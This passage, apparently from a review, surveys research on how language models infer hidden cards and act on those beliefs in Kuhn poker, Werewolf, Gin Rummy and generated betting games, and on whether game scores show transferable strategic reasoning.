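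In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston and colleagues made both measurements throughout five small games. They tested Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, which are small models without extended reasoning. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards each, Liar's Dice with one die each, and Dark Hex on a 2 by 2 board. Dark Hex is a connection game in which players can't see each other's pieces.

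Each model faced four opponents:

- a player that always bets
- a program trained by playing against itself
- a player that follows the equilibrium policy
- a player that calculates a belief and chooses a best response to it.

In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last of these only ever played a fixed fallback policy.

Each matchup (a combination of model, game and opponent) ran for 1,000 hands with each of ten seeds. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0. The models made about 1.19 million decisions in the main runs.

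The researchers asked for the model's belief in a separate call, which showed it the same position but not the action it had chosen. They compared its answer with their benchmark, the *equilibrium posterior*, which assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium policy.

They used total variation distance because the models sometimes gave probability to things that couldn't be true, such as a card the opponent couldn't hold. KL divergence, a common alternative, becomes infinite in such cases.

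### Beliefs that hardly moved

These are the average distances from the equilibrium posterior, where 0 is perfect, along with two simple baselines:

| Model | Stated belief | Equal probabilities | First belief, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 |

All three models did better than a player that gives every possibility the same probability. This baseline is easy to beat, since the figures for Kuhn poker imply that it spreads its probability over all three cards, including the one in the player's own hand.

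The three models did worse than a baseline player that never updates its first belief. Kingston and colleagues conclude that an agent could beat all three just by stating the probabilities from the deal, but their baseline uses more information than that. It starts with the equilibrium posterior at the player's first decision. In Kuhn poker, the second player makes only one decision, after seeing a check or a bet, so the baseline is exactly right every time that player acts.

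A fairer comparison uses only later decisions, when the opponent has moved again. At those decisions, the models' stated beliefs were 0.420 to 0.428 from the posterior, while beliefs left unchanged since the first decision were 0.417 to 0.491 away. The models were about as inaccurate as a player that ignored the new evidence.

Qwen's distance at these decisions in Kuhn poker was 0.50, the same as for the unchanged belief. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet would get this score by saying that the opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. The equilibrium opponent never bets the queen, so the player should be certain that the opponent holds the king. However, this benchmark is wrong for the opponent that always bets.

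### Did the actions follow the beliefs?

Kingston and colleagues then checked whether each action was a best response to the model's stated belief. An agent acting at random would pass this test half the time in Kuhn poker, which has two actions at every decision, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, which has up to twelve.

| Model | Agreement with stated belief | Chance level | Margin over chance where actions responded to the position |
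|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 52.8% | 37.6% | +19 points |
| OLMo | 39.0% | 36.1% | −4 points |
| Mistral | 43.1% | 37.5% | +17 points |

The last column leaves out matchups in which the model mostly chose the same action whatever it saw, because any agreement there is a coincidence. It covers 12 matchups for Qwen and only four each for OLMo and Mistral. It is based on the actions the models took, while the agreement column is based on the probabilities they gave to each action.

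Qwen's and Mistral's actions had some connection with their stated beliefs, but the test detected no connection for OLMo. When the researchers also counted any action within 0.01 units of the best as a best response, agreement rose, but so did the chance level, and the overall margins changed little. Near-ties like the one at 0.75 in the Kuhn example therefore don't explain the low agreement.

More accurate beliefs didn't consistently match the agent's actions better, either. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's actions matched its beliefs more often when those beliefs were further from the benchmark, but in Leduc poker they matched more often when the beliefs were closer to it.

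### Actions that never changed

The researchers checked whether the model always chose the same action when it had the same seat and legal actions. OLMo did this throughout Kuhn poker, so its card didn't affect its play.

Even so, OLMo's choice was within 0.01 units of the best at 83% of its Kuhn decisions, compared with 78% for Qwen and 80% for Mistral, which usually did respond to their cards. This is partly because two actions can be equally good. In one of player 1's equilibrium policies, player 1 always checks first, so a player who always does this would make no mistakes at that decision.

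There were 60 matchups in all. In 14, each seat saw only one position for each set of legal actions, so there was nothing to compare. In another eight, the equilibrium policy's most likely action never changed either. In the remaining 38:

- the model's action never varied with the position in 10
- it always did in 8
- it varied at some decisions but not others in 20.

A model that keeps making the same choice might be responding to the action's name or to its place in the list of options. Reversing the list changed 19% to 27% of the models' decisions. In Leduc poker, Mistral kept to the same named action in all 177 positions compared, so it was responding to the name.

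These results depend heavily on the temperature and the prompt. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.2, the number of matchups in which the action never varied fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50, including those where the equilibrium action was also constant. By this measure, OLMo went from never responding to its card in Kuhn poker to always responding to it. With an earlier version of the prompt, the two models' results were nearly reversed, with Mistral ignoring its card and OLMo mostly responding to it.

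A little randomness can also add variation to a constant response without making the response depend any more on the model's cards. The belief results were steadier, with distances of 0.252 to 0.298 and agreement of 40% to 54% at the higher temperature.

### Remembering earlier hands

Kingston and colleagues also tested each of the 15 pairs of model and game with a record of previous hands, given either as a one-line summary or as a summary with a transcript of recent hands. In two pairs, the model already varied its actions about as much as it could. The record made actions less repetitive in 9 of the other 13 pairs and slightly more repetitive in one.

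With the transcript, OLMo repeated a fixed action in 29% of its Kuhn poker decisions, down from 100%. But a longer prompt could have reduced the repetition even if the model didn't use its contents, and the researchers didn't test this by adding irrelevant text of the same length. At temperature 0.2, memory clearly reduced repetition in only 4 of the 15 pairs.

Memory didn't make the stated beliefs more accurate. With the transcript, Qwen's average distance from the benchmark rose from 0.25 to 0.30, OLMo's from 0.28 to 0.34 and Mistral's from 0.29 to 0.36. Some of the increase could reflect the models learning about their actual opponent, since the benchmark always assumes equilibrium play.

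Players could improve by studying their opponent's past actions. A scripted player that did this in Kuhn poker raised its winnings against the always-bet player from 0.14 units per hand in the first 100 hands to 0.34 afterwards, about the 1/3 that perfect play earns against that opponent.

The study found no clear improvement of this kind in the language models. However, it looked for improvement by comparing the first thousand hands with the second thousand, and even the scripted player, which did improve, showed little difference because it had adapted so early.

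### When to withhold a score

A belief score can be meaningless even when the software produces a number. Kingston and colleagues therefore withhold a score, and give the reason, in either of these cases:

- There are fewer than 30 usable decisions, or the program can't match the stated belief to the correct one.
- The model gives one action and one belief for every position in a group where the correct belief changes, or it never sees two different positions to compare.

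Of 180 belief scores, 123 passed this rule. Every score for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice passed, but the scores for 19 of the 24 matchups in Goofspiel and Dark Hex were withheld. In 14 of those 19, the games varied too little for a test, and only the other five showed a model failing to respond.

The rule is fairly lenient because a model passes if either its action or its belief changes. OLMo passed in Kuhn poker even though its action never changed. The separate margin for responsive matchups is therefore useful.

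### Two prompts, two opponents

The most serious problem with the agreement scores is that the belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent at all.

Suppose a model holds the queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet. When choosing an action, it might assume that the opponent bets at random, which makes the jack and king equally likely, so it should call. When asked separately for its belief, it reads that the opponent is unexploitable and puts the chance of a king at 80%, which means it should fold. The study would record a contradiction, although each answer was sensible for the opponent the model had in mind at the time.

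Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts. Until then, low agreement doesn't show that a model fails to act on its beliefs. The belief prompt also gives three steps for updating, so the accuracy scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A model's internal activity may contain better information than its answers. Sobotka and colleagues looked for it with *linear probes*, the simple statistical models mentioned earlier. In their larger version of Kuhn poker, this worked as follows:

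1. They had language models play 2,000 hands in which the researchers knew every card.
2. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside it, as it finished reading the prompt and before it chose an action.
3. They fitted a probe to 65% of the hands. It calculates *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *W* and *b* are fitted numbers, and converts the result into a probability for each card.
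4. They used another 15% of the hands to choose the probe's settings and tested it on the rest.

Across the three kinds of games, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about 1,300 poker hands with the answers included. It could learn how these particular opponents bet, while the language model was given no such examples.

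To check how much of the inference a probe was doing, the researchers trained a similar predictor on the raw game information. It did no better than chance at two of the three things they tested, which suggests that the language model had done some of the inference. But they ran this check only with Llama 3.1 70B, in games where both players repeatedly choose between two actions, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in poker.

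Those two-action games also produced the finding that better use of the probe's estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. That count includes very small gains, because a model falls short whenever it gives the worse action any probability. But the overall shortfall was large, with Llama achieving only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

One reason was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. When the researchers changed the order of the options, Llama still preferred the one labeled A.

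They also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a stronger opposing card. In poker, this shifted gpt-oss 20B's actions towards those it chose against a stronger card, but only about as often as expected by chance.

In the Kuhn example, a bet is three times as likely with a king as with a jack, so seeing a bet should raise the log odds of a king over a jack by log 3. Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' changes in log odds with those required by Bayes' rule. For poker, they calculated the required changes from how the actual opponent would act with each card, rather than from an equilibrium.

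In poker, the correlation for the beliefs read by the probes fell to less than half its starting value by the third turn. The models also tended to react too little to new evidence as games went on.

The newer models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated much more accurate beliefs in nearly all the tests, and their updating got worse more slowly. In 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini, without that reasoning, could have improved its payoff by following its own stated belief. The problem is therefore smaller in these models but hasn't disappeared. None of them is among the strongest available in late 2026.

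### A supplied belief in Werewolf

In their Werewolf audit, Gao and colleagues gave the agent a belief instead of asking for one. A program tracks how likely each player is to hold each role, and updates these probabilities after events such as votes and accusations:

new log odds = old log odds + *w* × *d* × *c*

Here, *w* is the weight of that type of event, *d* is whether it counts for or against the role, and *c* is how credible the source seems. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the result isn't a true Bayesian posterior. The prompt lists the main suspects but leaves the decision to the model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

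The agents' choices matched the top suspect on the list only 21% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on how much the agents used the beliefs, because a player can use the list to rule people out or speak more cautiously without targeting the top suspect.

The 21% also combines two sides with opposite interests. When only the werewolves' opponents received beliefs, their votes matched the top suspect 37% of the time. When only the werewolves received them, their votes matched 9% of the time. A werewolf's top suspect is usually a known teammate, so it has good reason not to vote for that player.

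The top suspect was also not always a good choice. In games where only the werewolves' opponents received beliefs, it was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among the eight other players.

Nevertheless, the side opposing the werewolves won more often when every player was given beliefs. Over 200 pairs of games, it won 39.0% with the beliefs and 20.5% without them. The witch, who can poison one player, chose the wrong target in 4 of 11 attempts with the beliefs and 22 of 29 without them.

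It is unclear how the beliefs affected the villagers' win rate. The villagers won 25.3% of games when only they received beliefs and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. If the beliefs worked by helping players identify werewolves, we would expect the first figure to be higher, though the gap could be chance. In a separate test, a prompt that pushed agents harder to follow the beliefs raised agreement with them from 25% to 28% but didn't improve the win rate.

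### Why the three figures can't be compared

The three studies all examine the link between beliefs and actions, but their headline figures measure different things:

| | Kingston and colleagues | Sobotka and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | model's answer in a separate call | probe of the model's activations | program with hand-chosen rules |
| What the figure counts | actions that are a best response to the belief | games where a best response would earn more than the model's play | actions that target the top suspect |
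| Result | 39% to 53% | about 95% | 21% |
| Meaning of a higher figure | closer link | weaker link | closer link |

The agreement rates for Kuhn poker and the werewolf game have different chance levels. A random player picks a best response half the time in Kuhn poker, but a random vote in the werewolf game hits the top suspect one time in eight when eight other players are alive. An action that ties for best also counts as agreement in Kuhn poker, while a vote for the second most likely werewolf counts as disagreement.

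### Estimating the opponent's hand in Gin Rummy

In Gin Rummy, nobody can calculate the equilibrium posterior, because nobody knows the equilibrium. Mishra and Aggarwal, in *Opponent Hand Estimation in Gin Rummy Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe the problem as circular. To infer a player's hand from their moves, you need to know how a rational player would move, but to play rationally, you need to estimate your opponent's hand.

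An assumption about the opponent breaks the circle. In the example from earlier sections, the opponent has taken the eight of clubs, and nine of the 35 cards the player hasn't seen are in the opponent's hand. Before considering why the opponent took the eight, each unseen card has a 9/35 chance of being there. If the opponent takes discards only to form or extend melds, the chances change:

| Unseen card | Before | After |
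|---|---|---|
| Each of the other three eights | 26% | 56% |
| Six of clubs, seven of clubs (each) | 26% | 42% |
| Each of the other 30 cards | 26% | 22% |

Several entries in a 2021 student research challenge estimated these chances from simulated games. Nguyen, Doan and Neller (2021), in *A Deterministic Neural Network Approach to Playing Gin Rummy*, used a version of Bayes' rule:

1. Simulate 10,000 games between simple scripted players.
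2. Count how often a player who holds a particular card makes each combination of draw and discard.
3. During a real game, multiply the current estimate for each unseen card by the matching frequency.
4. Rescale the estimates so that they add up to the number of unknown cards in the opponent's hand.

To have enough data, they treated equivalent suits alike. For example, a player who holds the king of clubs, takes the queen of clubs and discards the king of spades provides evidence about the same pattern in other suits. If they had fewer than 50 examples of a pattern, they left the estimates unchanged.

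Mishra and Aggarwal trained a neural network on about 50 million positions. Its input includes the discards the opponent declined and when each event happened, both of which PettingZoo's four card rows leave out.

Their agent uses the estimates to avoid helping its opponent. In one position, it had to choose between discarding the eight of clubs and the king of spades. Discarding the eight looked slightly better for its own hand, with a score of 4.94 against 4.88. But the opponent had just discarded a king, and the agent estimated that the eight would improve the opponent's hand by 1.61 points and the king by only 0.05. It subtracted 0.77 times these amounts from the scores and discarded the king.

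The agent won 57% of 1,500 games against a copy that was identical except that it treated all unseen cards as equally likely. This is good evidence that the agent's estimates of the hidden cards helped, at least against that opponent.

Hein, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Random Forests for Opponent Hand Estimation in Gin Rummy*, report a higher figure, 61% of 1,000 games, but it is weaker evidence. Their agent also considered how useful each card could be for future melds, which its opponent didn't. It weighted each possible meld by 1 − *p*⁴, where *p* is the estimated chance that the opponent holds the missing card. Most estimates were near 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.998, so the estimates can hardly have affected the agent's choices. Most of the improvement probably came from planning melds.

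Separate estimates for each card miss evidence that the opponent holds certain cards together. In the example, the six and seven of clubs each have a 42% chance of being in the opponent's hand. Multiplying those chances gives about 17% for both, but the correct figure under the same assumption is 29%, because the opponent may have taken the eight to complete that run. A player who multiplied the separate estimates would underestimate the danger of discarding the five of clubs. The methods of Nguyen and colleagues and of Mishra and Aggarwal both treat cards as independent.

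The evaluator knows the opponent's real hand, so they can score an estimate without knowing the correct posterior, but the choice of score matters. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the difference between each card's estimated probability and the truth, and reported 82.3% accuracy for their Bayesian method. Assigning every card a probability of zero would score 80.8%, since 42 of the 52 cards are not in the opponent's hand.

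That score rewards false certainty. If a card has a 26% chance of being in the opponent's hand, the correct estimate of 26% has an average error of 0.38, while an estimate of 0 has an average error of 0.26. Squaring the errors before averaging them fixes this, because the correct estimate then scores 0.19 and the estimate of 0 still scores 0.26.

It also helps to check *calibration*, which means that cards given a 20% chance of being in the opponent's hand should be there about 20% of the time. Hein and colleagues found their estimates poorly calibrated. Even when all four twos were in the discard pile, the estimated chance that the opponent held a two fell by only 0.025. They warn that their method may not work against an opponent very different from the one it learned from.

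An evaluator testing a language model could avoid the circular problem by using an opponent whose rules are known, such as the rule-based expert from Kelidari and colleagues' study. A program would deal many possible hands, apply the expert's rules to each, and keep the deals in which the expert makes the moves that the model saw. The share of those deals containing a particular card estimates the correct probability for that card. After several turns, few random deals would fit, so the program would need to try a very large number or generate fitting deals more efficiently.

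The evaluator could then give the language model the expert's rules, both when asking it to choose an action and when asking it to state a belief. Both answers would concern the same opponent, so a mismatch would be better evidence that the model wasn't acting on its beliefs.

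## What does success in a small game show about strategic reasoning elsewhere?

A high score in a game like Gin Rummy can look like evidence that a model reasons well about strategy in general. The argument has four steps:

1. Playing the game well requires reasoning about hidden information.
2. The agent plays the game well.
3. So the agent reasons about hidden information.
4. So it will reason that way in other settings, such as a negotiation or a market.

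Even if the score is sound, the other steps can fail, and checking them requires different kinds of evidence. The review *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly distinguishes new levels of a familiar game, which test robustness within its rules, from new games, which test transfer.

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A win rate in one game | The agent beats those opponents under those rules |
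| The same game with disguised rules | Its play doesn't depend on the familiar wording |
| New games of the same family | Its skill covers more than the games it has seen |
| Games of a different kind | Its skill is broader than one family |
| Training on one game and testing on another | The training taught something useful in both |
| Results from real negotiations or markets | The skill carries over to that work |

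Researchers have produced a good deal of evidence for the first five rows, but very little for the last.

### Can a player win without thinking about the hidden cards?

Success in Gin Rummy apparently doesn't require modeling the opponent's hand. The fixed expert built by Kelidari and colleagues never does this, yet it beat every agent they trained. It won mainly by lowering its own deadwood and knocking early, and went gin in fewer than 2% of its games. A language model with equally good results might be playing the same way, without considering what its opponent holds.

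Reasoning about the opponent's hand may still be useful in Gin Rummy. The expert might lose to a player who does it well. Mishra and Aggarwal's agent, for example, beat a copy of itself that didn't estimate the opponent's hand. The expert might also do worse under scoring that penalizes a bad knock, unlike the scoring in the standard environment. But until someone shows that a player who ignores the hidden cards does badly, a good score is weak evidence that an agent has reasoned about them.

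Even a good result against a perfect opponent may not require any inference. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker infers nothing from a bet. When it holds the queen, it still treats the jack and the king as equally likely, so it calls every bet. In all other decisions, it follows the equilibrium policy that always checks first.

In Kuhn poker, a first player whose only mistake is always calling a bet with the queen does as well against an equilibrium opponent as a perfect player would. Both lose 1/18 of a unit per hand, because calling and folding the queen each lose 1 unit on average. The player who always calls does worse only if the opponent notices and stops bluffing, and then loses another 1/9 of a unit per hand.

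### Could the agent be playing from memory?

Language models learn from text that includes advice on how to play popular games, so a model could follow a rule such as "knock early" without working out why it is good.

Li and colleagues, who added expert rules to poker prompts, point out that models were trained on poker books, forum discussions and computer analyses but still play far below expert level. They suspect that the models often misread the situation or fail to apply this knowledge to the decision at hand.

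One way to test for memory is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) does this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, the players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe.

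These are the shares of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent:

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Number version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Four of the six models played at least as well when the game was disguised as when it wasn't. They may still have relied on memory, because a model that recognises the disguised game can use what it knows about tic-tac-toe. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played almost perfectly in the disguised version, and it named the game in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. It may sometimes have recognised the game without naming it, but the simplest explanation is that it was working out many of its moves.

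Results in chess are less encouraging. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models made more illegal moves and worse legal ones as positions became less like those in ordinary games. The difference may come from the size of the games, since a model can work through the possibilities in tic-tac-toe but has to rely more on learned patterns in chess.

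The strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, also lost at Connect Four despite its familiarity. Each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random but lost all ten against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes. Both players see the whole board in Connect Four, so the results don't measure how well the models infer hidden cards.

### When the score measures the software

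An apparent strategy can also come from the harness. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found several examples when they rechecked their own study of seven models.

In one game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims that it is at least a certain value. The opponent can challenge the claim. The researchers limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning. It gave an empty reply in 1,274 of 1,280 decisions. The program recorded each empty reply as a claim of 1, which is always true, so the model appeared never to bluff.

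In a separate auction game, the program replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid. It did this for about 89% of Kimi's decisions, which made Kimi look like an excellent bidder when it had mostly failed to answer. Other models' ratings changed too, because some of their wins came against moves the program had filled in.

The wording of the rules also affected how often GPT-4o mini bluffed. When it had a number from 1 to 3, it bluffed 8% of the time with the original prompt and about 66% with two plainer descriptions of the same game. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time with all three. The cause of GPT-4o mini's change is unclear because the prompts differed in more than style, with only the original using the word "bluff". Still, its bluffing rate with one prompt would have been a poor guide to how it behaves.

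A model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it can reason strategically either, because a model can sound like an expert without doing the calculation an expert would. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) trained models to imitate professional reasoning about poker. Their explanations improved and fitted their actions better, but they still made factual mistakes and struggled to calculate which hands an opponent might hold.

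Changes in behaviour across many games can be more informative than success in one. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) ordered simple games by how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires. Three of its four models chose the equilibrium action less often as the number of steps grew, while GPT-OSS stayed near the maximum. We would expect this decline if the three models were trying to work through the steps and sometimes failing, but it could also occur because the harder games were less familiar.

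### New card games on demand

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a newly invented game. Lehrach and colleagues included some invented games in their code-writing study for this reason, and *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that can produce as many as an evaluator needs.

The program's games are all two-player games with hidden cards and betting, like Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. It uses a random number to choose the deck, the hand size, the betting order, and any extra rounds such as auctions, and it also writes the rulebook.

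One of the games uses eight cards, with three dealt to each player. Some players secretly receive a role that lets them look at one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player can take another look at a 50% risk of losing a chip, and then both draw a card. A pair of jacks adds 3 to a hand's score and every king subtracts 3, so a model that followed ordinary poker advice would value some of its cards wrongly.

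Random rules often make bad games. The program therefore plays each one 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if:

- the players make more than ten moves each on average
- one seat wins more than 65% of the games that have a winner
- too many of its conditions are almost always true or almost always false
- too many of its rounds hardly ever happen
- some part of the rules can never come into play.

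Only 2,000 of 12,351 games passed. From these, the researchers chose 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

They also measured five properties of every game, using simulated players rather than language models:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | how many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | how much the best action depends on what happens later in the deal |
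| Opponent dependence | how much the best action depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | how much a slightly wrong action costs |

None of these directly measures the value of inferring the opponent's cards. The information score sounds closest, but it compares a search that uses the player's own hand with one that ignores it, so a game could score highly even if the opponent's actions revealed nothing.

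### Who won, and at what?

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. They played every deal twice, swapping seats, with no memory carried over from one deal to the next. Nine models played in April and May 2026. The three marked with an asterisk joined in September and faced fewer opponents, so their ratings are less certain.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
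| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
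| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The difference between two ratings predicts one player's gain in chips minus the other's. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, this difference is twice the winner's gain, so GPT-6 Astra's lead of 3.28 over Llama predicts that it will win about 1.6 chips per deal.

Illegal moves can't explain these results. The harness listed the legal actions, and no model needed a random replacement move more than 0.33% of the time. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, but when Shadarevian and colleagues reran the games most likely to be affected, no model's rank changed by more than one place.

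The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games. The researchers chose those games partly by looking at where the models differed, which could exaggerate the effect. When they chose eight games by temporal contingency alone, the gap was still about 1.6 times as large. Higher stakes account for some of the increase, and adjusting for them lowered the figure for the original eight games from 1.7 to 1.35.

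**Planning mattered more than reading the opponent.** The gap between the six best models and the three worst was 1.89 chips wider in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least, but it narrowed as opponent dependence increased. The researchers had another model rate the reasoning in 9,778 moves. More reasoning about later play was associated with better results in games where later play mattered. They found no such association for reasoning about the opponent in games where the opponent mattered.

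All of these games hide cards, but the strongest models' lead seems to come mostly from planning ahead for the rest of the deal. This is partly because each match lasted only one deal, so the models had little chance to study an opponent.

**Using a strategy and working it out.** In another experiment, the models played against fixed programs on 20 of the games. Telling them exactly how the program would play gained them 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. On five games where the researchers could calculate the best response, they scored the models from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best:

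| Model | Told the strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores can be slightly above 1 by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude could use an opponent's strategy almost perfectly once they knew it. Llama gained nothing from knowing it on these five games, so its main problem was probably choosing good actions rather than lacking information.

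**An agent can reason well and still score badly.** GPT-6 Astra lost chips in one three-card game even though it correctly found the equilibrium, which includes bluffing with the jack. It bluffed against Llama, which called every time. GPT-5.4 found the same equilibrium but always folded the queen to a bet, and did well because the other players almost never bluffed. Scores in that game depended mostly on the opponents.

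### How close were they to perfect play?

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. They also checked 66,306 decisions from the tournament. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that gave up nothing against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

This is strong evidence that the best models can play small, unfamiliar card games well. It is weaker evidence that they make good inferences from an opponent's bets, because a Kuhn poker player can break even without making any. Most of the unsolved games were too large to solve, and they include nearly all of the hardest ones.

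The models also rarely randomised as equilibrium play requires. When given the same prompt ten times at points where a perfect player would vary its actions, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer. Provost and colleagues suspect that this predictability makes language models highly exploitable in full-sized poker. In the small games the loss was small, about 0.02 chips per deal for GPT-6 Astra and 0.06 on average for the top models. Those figures assume that the model plays perfectly everywhere else, and a larger game gives an opponent many more chances to exploit a habit.

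### Do the results predict other games?

The researchers tested the ratings on three sets of games that no model had played. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on a set as on the original 50 games, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two rankings.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ratings |
|---|---|
| Ten more from the same generator | 0.96 |
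| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three other card games | 0.66, 0.84 and 0.88 |
| A board game with a partly hidden map | 0.79 |
| A market in which two firms compete repeatedly | 0.78 |
| A negotiation over a four-part contract | 0.82 |
| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

The predictions for the first row were fixed before anyone played. The ratings also did not depend on how closely a game resembled Kuhn or Leduc poker, so remembered poker advice is an unlikely explanation.

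These correlations show that the ratings separate strong models from weak ones, but they are much weaker evidence of which strong model is best. Five of the ten models in the six-game test were strong and five were weaker, and the strong ones did better overall. A list that only divided the models into those two groups would have had a correlation of 0.87 with the combined results.

Among the five strong models alone, the original ratings correlated at 0.1 with the order in the market game and −0.4 with that in the board game. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and three of them were nearly tied in the original ratings. But someone choosing between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a task like the market game would have learned almost nothing from the card games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, another November evaluation, rated Gemini 3.8 Flash far above GPT-6 Astra, but the two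 are too close to rank here.

Results in the card games and the six new games might correlate only because better models do better at everything. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues compared their ratings with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. LMArena correlated with results in the six new games at 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the card games. After they controlled for LMArena, the correlation between the card games and the new games was still 0.90.

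That suggests the card games measure something that LMArena doesn't, but the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena put the same five models in the top half. It predicted worse mostly because it ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra fifth out of the ten, and the new games reversed those two places. LMArena also isn't a test of reasoning, so a harder control, such as a mathematics benchmark, might explain more of the result.

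The market and the negotiation are also games, with written rules, a limited set of actions and an exact score. Real negotiators may have to find out what is negotiable and decide whom to trust, and they can change the terms of the discussion. The result is good evidence that the skill isn't limited to betting, but it doesn't show how well a model would negotiate for a company.

### Does learning one card game help with another?

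Training a model on one game and testing it on another gives more direct evidence about whether card-playing skill itself carries over than comparing different models does. Strong models differ from weak ones in many ways, so comparing them can't settle the question. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (Wang, Bie et al., 2025) used this kind of training and testing with eight games and three small models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B.

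They had existing game programs play thousands of games, then trained the language models to copy the winners' moves. For mahjong, they used records of human experts. They trained some versions of each model on a single game, and another version on a mixture of 3.1 million examples from all eight games.

The mixture raised the models' win rates in DouDizhu, a Chinese game for three players, from 9–16% to 85–88%. In GuanDan, a related game for two teams of two, it raised them from zero to 63–70%.

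In Gin Rummy, training raised average scores from between −0.53 and −0.36 to between 0.18 and 0.19. This is a modest gain because RLCard's payoffs, which were used for scoring, give 0.2 for a knock and 1 for gin, so the trained models scored about what a player would get by knocking in every game. The models also learned from a simple program playing against opponents that moved at random, and they were tested against random opponents too.

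GPT-4o, without special training, scored 0.405, which under these payoffs means it must have gone gin in at least a quarter of its games. Waiting for gin works well against random opponents, so the trained models had learned to copy a habit that wasn't the best for the opponent they faced.

The effects of training on other games were uneven. Each entry shows the score before and after training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen | Llama | GLM |
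|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuanDan | DouDizhu | 9% to 29% | 16% to 46% | 13% to 45% |
| DouDizhu | GuanDan | 0% to 1% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1% |
| Leduc poker | No-limit hold'em | 1.25 to 7.58 | −2.10 to 6.98 | −0.44 to 6.02 |
| Leduc poker | Gin Rummy | −0.53 to −0.58 | −0.46 to −0.52 | −0.36 to −0.42 |
| Gin Rummy | DouDizhu | 9% to 4% | 16% to 7% | 13% to 8% |

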